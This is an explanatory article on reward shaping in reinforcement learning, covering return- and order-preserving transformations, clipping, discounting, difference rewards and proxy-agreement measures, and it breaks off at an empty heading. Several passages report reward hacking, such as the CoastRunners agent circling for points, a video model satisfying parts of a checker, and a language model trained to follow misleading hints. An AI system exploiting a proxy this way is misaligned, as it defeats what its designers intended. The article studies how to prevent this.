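# Return-preserving reward transformations: designing a proxy return that rises with the true return

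## Rewards, returns and proxies: the terms and a worked example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Designers use the reward to represent a goal, such as delivering a parcel or winning a game, and the agent shifts towards behaviour that has earned high reward before. They often train the agent on an altered version of the reward that best expresses their goal, because the original arrives too rarely or is too hard to compute. A return-preserving reward transformation is an alteration that adds the same constant, possibly zero, to the total reward for every complete course of action. A weaker guarantee is that only the ranking of those totals stays the same, and many commonly used alterations come with no guarantee at all.

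### The basic terms

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions the agent can take, the probability of each next state after each action, a probability for each starting state, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. For a robot that carries parcels around a building, a state might record the robot's position, its battery charge and whether it still holds the parcel, and an action might be a move into the next corridor.

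At each time step, the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a single number, the reward. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training consists of changing the policy. An episode is one run from a start state to an ending, such as a finished delivery or an expired time limit, after which the robot starts again. Some tasks, such as controlling a chemical plant, have no natural ending. A trajectory is the complete sequence of states and actions in an episode.

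The return of a trajectory τ is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1:

G(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes at once, 9 if it comes one step later and about 3.5 if it comes ten steps later. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. Tasks that never end usually need a γ below 1, since a reward of 1 at every step would otherwise add up to infinity. With discounting, it adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

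One policy can produce many different trajectories, because the policy may choose at random and the world may respond at random. The measure of a policy π is therefore its expected return, the average return weighted by probability:

J(π) = E[G(τ)] = Σ P(τ | π) · G(τ)

The sum runs over all trajectories τ, and P(τ | π) is the probability that π produces τ. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher J, so more than one policy can be optimal.

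### Why designers change the reward

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a reward's role in defining the task from its role in providing "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn to solve it. A reward can define the task perfectly and still give the agent almost no help in learning to solve it.

The usual problem is that the reward is sparse. It is zero almost everywhere, so an agent that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, a 2026 paper, describes training a video-generation model to draw solutions to puzzles, with a reward of 1 for a video that solved the puzzle and 0 for any other. On mazes, which the model already solved 66.1% of the time, success rose to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a puzzle in which coloured paths must join matching endpoints and fill a grid,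 it went from 2.4% to 2.5%. The training method compares sixteen attempts at the same puzzle and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so the model learns nothing from sixteen failures, which all score 0. A denser reward, which gave partial credit for such things as leaving the given endpoints in place and covering the grid, raised FlowFree success to 7.9%, which is still low.

Delayed rewards also make learning harder. In chess, the reward comes at the end of the game, often dozens of moves after the blunder that decided it, and the learning algorithm has to determine which moves deserve credit or blame. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of the field, still counts sparse, delayed and weakly informative rewards among the central obstacles to efficient learning.

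Many algorithms keep running estimates of the return to expect from each action. According to *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022), adding a constant to every reward works like changing the initial values of these estimates. A positive constant makes them too low, so the agent tends to stay with actions that have already produced reward. A negative constant makes them too high, so the agent explores untried actions. The paper treats such a shift as leaving the best policy unchanged. This is true for tasks in which every episode has the same length and for discounted tasks that never end, but not for tasks in which the agent's behaviour determines when the episode ends.

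These alterations are called reward shaping. *ARMS* (2026), a paper on training several agents at once, defines it broadly as adding a term to the original reward or replacing that reward altogether, and warns that the change may alter the policy the agent learns. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, argues that each added component gives the policy something new to exploit, so sparse rewards are harder to exploit. The survey also credits sparse rewards with leaving room for surprising behaviour, such as "Move 37", an unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo, whose reward did not prescribe how to play. Adding guidance therefore speeds up learning but creates a risk of exploitation. In the video experiment, too, the denser reward needed a penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour. When the researchers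 removed the penalty, the model could drift into visually implausible patterns that satisfied parts of the automatic checker.

### True reward and proxy reward

The true reward expresses what the designers want, and the true return is the return under it. The proxy reward is the one the agent trains on, and the proxy return is the return under that reward. The two rewards can be very close. In one test in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), a language model answers multiple-choice exam questions, some of which come with a hint. The true reward is 1 for the correct answer. The proxy reward is 1 for the hinted answer if there is a hint, and for the correct answer if there is none. The two rewards differ only when a hint points to a wrong answer, and in those cases training on the proxy teaches the model to follow the hint.

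In that test the researchers know both rewards, because they built them. Developers of language models usually don't know the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that true human preferences are expensive, noisy and hard to observe, so developers train against learned or engineered scores instead. They can't apply a rule known to be safe to a true reward they can't write down. The exact guarantees apply when designers start from a reward they trust and change it to help learning. Otherwise, they have to settle for approximate agreement.

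*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a well-known case of a proxy diverging from its goal. OpenAI was training an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

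DeepMind (2020) later described the points for targets as a shaping reward that had changed the optimal policy, which can happen when shaping is not potential-based (that is, when it does more than reward changes in a number assigned to each state). This description is slightly generous, because the agent's reward had no separate term for progress, so OpenAI had not added guidance to a reward for finishing. Either way, the agent could collect a small reward without limit, and the total outweighed everything the designers cared about.

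### The delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot has only three possible trajectories, and rewards are not discounted. In A, it delivers the parcel quickly, in 2 steps, and the true return is 8. In B, it delivers the parcel carefully, in 4 steps, and the true return is 12 because the parcel arrives in better condition. In C, it circles without delivering anything until the episode ends after 10 steps, and the true return is 0.

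Now the designer decides that the rewards are too low and wants to add 3. The simple options are to add it at every step or once, at the end of the episode.

| Trajectory | Steps | True return | Return with 3 added at every step | Return with 3 added only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: quick delivery | 2 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| B: careful delivery | 4 | 12 | 24 | 15 |
| C: circling, no delivery | 10 | 0 | 30 | 3 |

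If the robot gets a bonus of 3 on every step, circling has the highest return. The robot collects the bonus ten times in C, four times in B and twice in A, and the 30 points it gets in C outweigh the whole value of a delivery. If the bonus comes only at the end, the robot collects it exactly once in each trajectory, including the failed one, so all three returns rise by the same amount and their order doesn't change.

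Whether a bonus changes the ranking depends on its size as well as on where it is given. If the designer adds c to every step, the returns become 8 + 2c for the quick delivery, 12 + 4c for the careful delivery and 10c for circling. Circling overtakes the quick delivery once c exceeds 1, and the careful delivery once c exceeds 2. A designer who tried a bonus of 0.5 would see no change in the ranking and might conclude that such bonuses are safe.

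*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) explains when adding a constant c to the reward at every step preserves the ranking of trajectories. Without a discount, this adds c times the length of a trajectory to its return. If all trajectories from a given state have the same length, their returns change by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. If the lengths differ, the ranking can change. In the paper's example, an agent in a grid loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If the reward is shifted from −1 to +1 per step, the best policy is to avoid the goal for as long as possible.

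The mistake can also arise without anyone choosing a bonus. Designers often learn a reward function by showing people pairs of short clips of behaviour, asking which is better, and fitting a reward whose sums over the clips predict the answers. When the two clips are equally long, adding a constant to every step raises both sums by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change. The reward therefore fits the answers equally well with any constant, and the learned reward can contain one that makes circling increase the return. Knox and colleagues report that this problem arose "dramatically" in their experiments.

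The same hazard exists when language models write the reward function. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that repeated per-step bonuses in such functions can favour longer trajectories or a delayed ending. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone avoids the accumulation, but it can still change which trajectory ranks highest. For the delivery robot, a single bonus of 5 for passing a milestone that lies only on the quick route would raise A from 8 to 13, above the careful delivery at 12. The end bonus in the table leaves the ranking unchanged because every trajectory receives it.

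### What a safe change should preserve

Which changes of reward behave like the bonus at the end, and which like the bonus at every step? In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask more broadly, "When is it safe to optimise a proxy?" The answer depends on which property the change must preserve. Abel and colleagues describe a task in three ways, as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories, and show that these place different requirements on a reward.

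The order of trajectories is their ranking by return, G. For the robot, this order is B, A, C. The order of policies is their ranking by expected return, J, and it includes policies that mix trajectories. For example, a policy that makes the quick delivery half the time and the careful delivery half the time has an expected return of 10, which ranks it between always making the quick delivery and always making the careful one. The set of best policies contains only those at the top of the policy ranking, which here are the policies that always make the careful delivery.

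When outcomes depend on chance, a transformation that keeps the order of trajectories can still change the order of policies, because a policy's average return depends on the sizes of the returns and not just on their ranking. Keeping the set of best policies guarantees little about the order of the rest. Adding 1.5 to the reward at every step of the robot's task changes the returns to 11 for A, 18 for B and 15 for C. The careful delivery is still best, but circling now ranks above the quick delivery.

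Preserving the best policy is enough for an agent that is sure to find it. Much of the theory uses this standard, including the founding paper on potential-based shaping, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). But in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) observe that learning algorithms in practice often have no guarantee of finding the best policy, and suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole order of policies. Abel and colleagues make a similar point with a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. A task defined only by its best policy does not specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. The robot with a bonus of 1.5 per step has a similar problem. If it has so far discovered only the quick delivery and the circling,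 training will move it towards the circling, and it may never find the careful delivery, which would have scored higher.

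## Degrees of agreement between a proxy return and the true return

A proxy return can match the true return exactly, keep only its ranking of trajectories, or keep less than that. The table lists six degrees of agreement, from strongest to weakest, with an example of each for the delivery robot. G is the true return of a trajectory and G′ is its proxy return. Each condition must hold across all trajectories that can occur.

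| Agreement | Condition | Example | A: quick delivery | B: careful delivery | C: circling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | G′ = G | the true return itself | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Equal up to a constant | G′ = G + k | 3 added at the end | 11 | 15 | 3 |
| Positive affine | G′ = aG + b, with a > 0 | return doubled, then 3 added | 19 | 27 | 3 |
| Strictly increasing | G′ = f(G), where f always rises | return squared | 64 | 144 | 0 |
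| Weakly increasing | G′ = f(G), where f never falls | 1 for any delivery, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Same best trajectory | G′ and G peak at the same trajectory | 1.5 added at every step | 11 | 18 | 15 |

The first two rows are return-preserving, and the first four are order-preserving, or monotone. Adding a constant keeps the gaps between returns, so the careful delivery is still worth 4 more than the quick one. A positive affine transformation multiplies every gap by the same positive factor. Doubling the returns makes the gap between A and B 8 and the gap between A and C 16, so the first is still half the second. Squaring changes that proportion, because the gap between A and B becomes 80 and the gap between A and C becomes only 64. The ranking stays the same, but the proportions matter when chance determines which trajectory a policy produces. Squaring preserves the ranking here only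 because no return is negative. A return of −3 would become 9 and rank above circling.

A weakly increasing proxy can give the same return to two trajectories whose true returns differ, but it never ranks the worse one higher. For example, a reward of 1 for any delivery gives the robot no reason to take care with the parcel, but it never scores circling above delivering. A proxy that is zero for every trajectory is also weakly increasing, so the usefulness of such a proxy depends on which differences in true return it ignores.

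Neither of the degrees of agreement in the last two rows implies the other. The delivery reward gives the quick and careful deliveries the same highest return, so it does not single out the best trajectory. The bonus of 1.5 per step does single it out, but reverses the order of the other two trajectories.

### Which reward changes keep the returns

Designers usually change the reward at individual steps, so they need to know what degree of agreement each kind of change produces. In their paper on partial identifiability, Skalse and colleagues answer this for tasks with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. They represent the end of an episode as a state that the agent never leaves and that gives zero reward.

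Under their Theorem 3.7, only two kinds of reward change keep the return of every trajectory from a start state exactly the same. The first changes rewards only for steps that no trajectory from a start state can contain. The second is potential-based shaping in which the designer assigns each state s a potential Φ(s), with zero for all start and terminal states, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For example, suppose the careful delivery has rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 12, with no discount, and the designer gives the halfway state a potential of 5. The robot gains 5 on entering that state and loses 5 on leaving it, so the rewards become 0, 5, −5 and 12, which still add up to 12.

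Any change to the reward that leaves every complete return the same must add exactly γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where Φ is a potential that depends only on the state. To see why, consider a state s that the agent can reach after n steps. The return of the whole trajectory is the return of those n steps plus γⁿ times the return of the rest. The whole return has not changed, and the first n steps are the same however the trajectory continues, so the change must subtract the same amount from the return of every continuation. That amount depends only on s, so we can call it Φ(s). The reward for a single step from s to s′ is the return from s minus γ times the return from s′, so it must have changed by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

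The same argument covers the next two rows of the table. If all start states share a potential k instead of zero, every return falls by k. If the designer also multiplies all rewards by a positive constant, the new return is a positive affine transformation of the original. Skalse and colleagues prove that these methods, combined with arbitrary changes to the rewards for unreachable steps, give every reward function whose return is related to the true return in these ways.

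Whether trajectories start at the same potential matters when the robot can begin in more than one place. Suppose the depot has potential 0 and the lobby has potential 10. Shaping then subtracts 10 from the return of every trajectory that starts in the lobby. A careful delivery from the lobby with a true return of 12 drops to 2, while a quick delivery from the depot stays at 8. The robot does not choose where it starts, so its best behaviour from each place is unchanged. But comparing shaped returns across start states can give the wrong order. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, prove the corresponding result for probability distributions over trajectories: shaping with an arbitrary potential is guaranteed to preserve the order of these distributions only if they have the same distribution of start states.

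### Which reward changes keep the order

The changes that preserve order are harder to characterise. Theorem 3.10 concerns the ordering of fragments by return, which is the relevant comparison when people judge short clips. A fragment is any possible stretch of behaviour, from an empty one with return zero to a long partial run. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant keeps the order of fragments in every environment, as does changing the reward for an impossible step. Apart from changes to impossible steps, any change that keeps the order must also preserve the ranking of the individual rewards and leave zero at zero, because a single step and the empty stretch are both fragments. For example, if a step's reward moves from zero to 3, that step no longer ties with the empty fragment.

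The designer's freedom between these limits depends on the environment. In one of the paper's examples, the agent stays in a single state and has two actions, with rewards 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice gives a return of 1 + γ, the same as taking the second once. This equality fixes the ratio between the two rewards, so the designer can safely only multiply both by a constant. In another example, the first step gives a positive reward and all later steps give zero, so the designer can replace that reward with any other positive number.

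Theorem 3.11 concerns how returns order complete trajectories from start states, which determines what counts as the best course of action. Potential-based shaping with the same potential at every start state, positive scaling and changes to unreachable steps all preserve this order. Skalse and colleagues note that other changes also preserve it in some environments. For example, raising the delivery robot's return for the careful delivery from 12 to 13 keeps the ranking intact, but no combination of shaping and scaling turns the returns 8, 12 and 0 into 8, 13 and 0. The paper leaves the exact set of order-preserving changes as an open problem, so a designer who makes any other change has to check the order for the task at hand.

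### Increasing every reward does not preserve the sum

Applying an increasing function to each reward can change the order of the returns. Take two trajectories with rewards (3, 0) and (2, 2). Their returns are 3 and 4, so the second is better. Squaring each reward gives (9, 0) and (4, 4), which sum to 9 and 8, so the first is now better. This happens because squaring before adding favours a trajectory whose reward is concentrated in one step. Squaring the two returns instead gives 9 and 16, which keeps the order.

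If rewards can occur in any combination, very few functions can be applied to the reward at every step without changing the order of returns. Without a discount, the pairs (x, y) and (x + y, 0) have equal sums, so a function f that preserves the order must satisfy f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) + f(0). The only increasing functions that satisfy this for all x and y are straight lines, f(x) = ax + b. If trajectories can also differ in length, a single reward x must have the same proxy return as the pair (x, 0), so b must be zero, which rules out the bonus at every step that made the robot circle.

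Applying the function to the whole return avoids the problem but can turn frequent rewards into sparse ones. The total is known only at the end of the episode, so the agent has to wait until then for its reward unless the state keeps a running total.

Clipping is the best-known per-step change of this kind. If a designer caps every reward at 1, a trajectory with rewards (1, 1) keeps its return of 2, while the return of a trajectory with a single reward of 10 drops to 1. Clipping reverses the order of these two returns even though it never reverses the order of two individual rewards. It favours many small rewards over one large one, which is the opposite of squaring's effect.

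In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) used a severe form of clipping to train the same kind of neural network on seven Atari 2600 games. The reward was the change in the game's score. Because scores vary greatly in scale from game to game, they set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, and left zeros unchanged. This let them use one learning rate for all the games. They acknowledged that the agent could no longer distinguish rewards of different sizes, which might affect its performance. When tested on the unmodified games, the method still beat earlier approaches in six of the seven and a human expert in three.

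van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, explain what the clipped agent was really learning to do. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, which clipping reduces to 1. Since most non-zero rewards in Atari games are larger than 1, the agent learned to collect rewards as often as possible, whatever their size. Many of the games happen to reward this strategy, but not all. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), clipping makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve. The good overall results therefore say more about how Atari games award points than about the safety of clipping.

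Later methods dealt with reward scale without clipping. Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed Pop-Art, which trains on the original rewards but subtracts a running average from the values the network has to predict and divides by a running measure of their spread. Whenever either number changes, the method adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions, converted back to the original units, stay the same. This rescaling is a positive affine transformation inside the learning algorithm and does not change the agent's goal. Another method applies a squashing function to the estimate of total future reward rather than to each reward. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as the dominant way of handling unclipped rewards in Atari at the time.

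### Changing the discount factor

*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) groups clipping with another common change to the agent's objective, the use of different discount factors for training and evaluation. This leaves every reward as it was but can still change the order of the returns.

Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, give a two-step example in which going left gives rewards of 0.5 and 0.5, and going right gives 0 and 2. Without a discount the totals are 1 and 2, so right is better. With a discount factor γ, left is worth 0.5 + 0.5γ and right is worth 2γ. These are equal at γ = 1/3, and left is worth more when γ is lower. The paper also reports that in a grid world where an ordinary step gives a reward of −1 and a step in a puddle gives −0.5, an agent with a discount factor below about 0.7 preferred to stay in the puddle. Its total reward was −11,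 compared with −6.5 for walking to the goal.

Designers accept this risk because training often becomes unstable when γ is close to 1. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Tessler and Mannor found that performance fell when γ was above 0.99, because learning became unstable, and when it was lower, because the agent became short-sighted. They change the reward to compensate for the discount. If the designer divides the reward at step t by γᵗ, discounting cancels the division, and the discounted return of the new reward equals the undiscounted return of the original. The new reward depends on time as well as state, and the factor 1/γᵗ grows quickly. With γ = 0.9, it is about 194 at step 50.

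A discounted proxy return cannot always preserve the order of the true returns if its reward ignores the time step. Suppose an episode consists of two steps in the same state, and at each step the agent chooses action x, worth 1, or action y, worth 2. The true return is undiscounted, so "x then y" and "y then x" both earn 3. Now suppose the proxy return uses a discount factor γ below 1 and fixed rewards p for x and q for y. The two sequences still tie only if p + γq = q + γp, which requires p = q. But then "x then x" and "y then y" also tie, although their true returns are 2 and 4, so no fixed pair of rewards preserves the order.

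Tessler and Mannor state that a compensating reward must in general depend on time. They prove that when γ is 0, it can be impossible to preserve the order of trajectories even with a time-dependent reward, because the agent counts only its first reward. Two trajectories that begin with the same step then get the same discounted return, even if one ends with a gain of 2 and the other with a loss of 1. For larger discount factors, their method learns a compensating reward by comparing pairs of the agent's past trajectories. On Hopper with γ = 0.99, it raised the average return from about 3,200 to about 3,400, a modest gain that required considerably more computation.

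### Difference rewards

Designers can also build a proxy so that its order is right from the start. Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA, studied systems in which many agents learn at once and the designer cares only about the performance of the whole. Paying every agent the system's total return aligns their goals, but in a large system the actions of all the others drown out the effect of any one agent. The difference reward pays agent i the system's return minus the return the system would have had without that agent:

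Dᵢ = G(with agent i) − G(without agent i)

The subtracted term does not depend on agent i's actions. If the other agents' behavior stays fixed, Dᵢ equals the system's return minus a constant, so any change by agent i that raises its own reward also raises the system's return.

Suppose a north room holds one parcel worth 10, a south room holds one worth 6, and two robots each choose a room to fetch from. If the second robot goes north, the first gets a difference reward of 0 for going north and 6 for going south, with team returns of 10 and 16 respectively. If the second robot goes south, the first gets 10 for going north and 0 for going south, with team returns of 16 and 6. In both cases, the choice with the higher difference reward also has the higher team return.

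The guarantee applies only while the other robot's choice stays fixed. When the robots go to different rooms, the team earns 16, but the first robot's reward is 10 if it goes north and 6 if it goes south. So across all joint outcomes, its reward is not a function of the team's return.

### Measuring the agreement

For most real proxies no construction guarantees the order, so researchers have developed ways to measure how much of it survives. One approach compares the proxy with a person's judgements. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes pairs of trajectories that a person has ranked, ranks the same pairs by proxy return, and counts the agreements:

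TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the proxy's ranking and the person's ranking put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the proxy, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. The designer does not need to write down the true reward.

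Compared with a ranking of the delivery robot's trajectories by true return, all four order-preserving proxies in the table score 1. The reward for any delivery orders two pairs correctly and ties the third, so it scores 0.82. The bonus of 1.5 per step reverses one of the three pairs and scores 0.33, and a bonus of 3 per step reverses two and scores −0.33.

The coefficient reflects how many comparisons are reversed, but not how much each reversal matters. In the paper's example, a reward function for a self-driving car gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked. A person would presumably prefer to stay parked. The other five of the six comparisons agree, so the coefficient is 0.67, even though the one reversal would put a car on the road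 that crashes on one trip in ten.

The result also depends on which trajectories people rank. If the trajectories all show similar behaviour, the coefficient can miss misalignment in other behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting varied behaviour from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their small test environment, scores from 12 such trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

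They also tested whether the coefficient helps people choose a reward. Eleven reinforcement-learning practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions for an agent that has to find food and water on a small grid. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% with the coefficient, and 95% with an added plot of the rankings. The comparison somewhat favoured the coefficient, because the "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure rather than from a person.

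In a second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder task of setting the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. This time one of the researchers had judged the video clips by eye. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the designer had seen the coefficient, and in 20% when the designer had not. The groups had only six and five members, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Tuning was slow either way, averaging 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without.

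The researchers therefore also trained reward functions to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient directly. With 148 ranked pairs, this method achieved a landing rate of 70%, compared with 50% for the standard training method, but the difference was not statistically significant. The game's built-in reward achieved 100%.

When a reference reward is available, researchers can compare the two reward functions directly. Simple numerical distance is a poor guide. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 moves the function a long way without changing any ranking, while a reward function with tiny values lies very close to its own negative, although the two rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that first remove such irrelevant differences. The calculation has three steps:

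- **Standardise.** Replace each reward function with a standard version, the same for all functions that differ only by potential-based shaping or by moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing the average.
- **Normalise.** Divide the standard version by a measure of its size, so that positive scaling makes no difference.
- **Compare.** Measure the distance between the two results.

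The STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order, but they can still order trajectories differently. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to two states, one with a reward of 4 and the other with a reward of 6. Swapping these values keeps the average at 5, so the distance is zero, but it reverses the order of the two trajectories. Conversely, squaring the robot's returns leaves the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient at 1 but changes how some mixtures of the trajectories compare, so the distance is positive.

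The main attraction of STARC is that it bounds regret, the true return an agent loses by following the proxy. Suppose training on the proxy moves an agent from one policy to another that the proxy rates at least as highly. The true return can then fall by at most a constant times the STARC distance, with the fall measured as a fraction of the range from the worst policy to the best. For any two reward functions, some such move also lowers the true return by at least another constant times the distance. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC and DARD, two earlier distances.

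Distance estimates are less reliable in larger environments. Skalse and colleagues compared a reward for a simulated robot arm with a shaped version of itself. The true distance was 0, but the estimate from samples was about 0.9 because sampling noise always adds to the total. The estimates still ranked the test rewards correctly, with the negated reward farthest away at 1.7, but a designer could not have told from the 0.9 that the shaping was harmless.

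Skalse and colleagues say the distances take little computation. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that the better-performing versions need the expected return from every state, and that estimating it can take as much work as training a policy, which a direct comparison is supposed to avoid. Their alternative works from samples that cover only a small part of the possible transitions. Such samples are common. For example, on a 10-by-10 grid, a formula that considers every pair of squares involves at least 10,000 transitions, but an agent that can only move to neighbouring squares will experience fewer than 400 of them.

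## From trajectories to policies: what chance does to a monotone proxy

An order-preserving proxy, such as any strictly increasing function of the true return, gives one trajectory a higher return than another exactly when the first has a higher true return. If the agent's actions fully determine what happens, the proxy and the true return have the same optimal policies. A delivery robot that can pick any of its three trajectories will pick the careful delivery whether the returns are 8, 12 and 0 or their squares, 64, 144 and 0. Picking at random cannot do better, because an average never exceeds the largest number in it.

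Most environments involve some chance, so the agent chooses between probability distributions over trajectories. It compares their average returns, which depend on the sizes of the individual returns as well as their order.

### The robot and the unreliable lift

Suppose the careful route uses a lift that sometimes breaks down, leaving the robot circling until the episode ends. The robot can still make the quick delivery for certain. The careful route produces trajectory B if the lift works and trajectory C if it doesn't. The table compares the options under the true return and two increasing functions of it.

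| Option | Expected true return | Expected squared return | Expected square root of the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick delivery for certain | 8 | 64 | 2.83 |
| Careful route, lift works half the time | 6 | 72 | 1.73 |
| Careful route, lift works three-quarters of the time | 9 | 108 | 2.60 |

When the lift works half the time, the robot should make the quick delivery, but a robot trained on squared returns takes the careful route because its expected squared return is 72, compared with 64 for the quick delivery. With the better lift, the robot should take the careful route, but one trained on the square roots of returns avoids it. By true return, the careful route is worth trying once the lift works more than two-thirds of the time. Squaring lowers that threshold to 44%, and taking the square root raises it to 82%. Squaring widens the gaps between high returns, which makes the agent take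 too many risks, while taking the square root narrows them, which makes it too cautious.

A small bonus at every step can do the same damage. A bonus of 0.5 per step changes the robot's returns to 9, 14 and 5, which are still in the right order. But an even chance of careful delivery or circling now averages 9.5, which beats the certain 9 for quick delivery. Any bonus above 0.4 leads the robot to the wrong choice with this lift, whereas without chance the bonus had to exceed 1 to put any two trajectories in the wrong order.

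The sizes matter just as much when a designer writes a reward from scratch. If the self-driving car gets 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, driving has a higher expected return than staying parked as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, cite a 2023 study by Knox and others of published reward functions for autonomous driving. Even under the most risk-averse of these functions, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as the study's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US and still be acceptable.

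### Why only straight lines keep every gamble in order

The general result is older than reinforcement learning. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern represented preferences between gambles by assigning each outcome a number, its utility, and ranking gambles by their expected utility. Two sets of utilities give the same ranking of all gambles only if one is a positive affine transformation of the other.

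To see why, take a lowest return L, a highest return H and any return G between them. Getting G for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that gives H with probability p = (G − L)/(H − L) and L otherwise. A proxy f that ranks gambles in the same way must also treat these two as equal:

f(G) = f(L) + p · (f(H) − f(L))

Once the designer has chosen f(L) and f(H), every value in between must lie on the straight line between them. For the robot, a guaranteed quick delivery is worth the same as a two-thirds chance of the careful one. A proxy that gives 0 for circling and 144 for the careful delivery must therefore give 96 for the quick one, but squaring gives only 64.

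In their paper on partial identifiability, Skalse and colleagues translate this into changes of reward. By their Theorem 3.12, the only changes that preserve the ranking of all probability distributions over trajectories by expected return are those that Theorem 3.11 lists for the order of trajectories: shaping with the same potential at every start state, positive scaling, changes to unreachable steps, and combinations of these. Some environments allow further changes that preserve the order of trajectories, but these do not preserve the ranking of distributions.

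The theorem's condition is slightly stricter than most designers need, because it covers gambles that no policy can produce. For example, swapping the rewards of two equally likely next states leaves every policy's expected return unchanged. The swap still violates the condition, because the condition also covers gambles that reach one state more often than the other.

Learning a reward from people's judgements runs into the same limit. If people compare trajectories without ever making a mistake, their answers reveal the order of the returns but not the gaps. Skalse and colleagues point out that this is too little information to find the best policy when outcomes depend on chance. Oddly, mistakes can supply what is missing. A common model assumes that people err more often when two returns are close:

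P(prefer τ₂ to τ₁) = exp(βG(τ₂)) / (exp(βG(τ₁)) + exp(βG(τ₂)))

Here β measures how reliably people choose. With β = 0.25, they would prefer the careful delivery to the quick one 73% of the time, and the quick one to circling 88% of the time. The log odds of these choices are 1 and 2, so the second gap in return must be twice the first. This works only if people's errors follow the formula and the designer has enough comparisons to measure the percentages accurately.

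### When a designer wants a curve

Designers do not always care about the average return. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the example of one policy that reliably gets a return of 5 and another that gets 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 5.5, but a designer might reasonably prefer the first. Most people would take a certain $900,000 over an even chance of $2,000,000 or nothing, because the larger sum is less than twice as useful to them.

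Economists model this attitude with a concave function, one that rises ever more slowly. Under the square root, for example, the certain $900,000 scores 949 and the gamble scores 707. A designer who feels this way about returns should train the agent on a concave function of the return. That function is the true return, and the original return was an imperfect proxy for it. Applying a curve merely for convenience, for example to shrink large numbers, is dangerous because it gives the agent an attitude to risk that the designer didn't choose.

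### Why ordinary rewards cannot pay it

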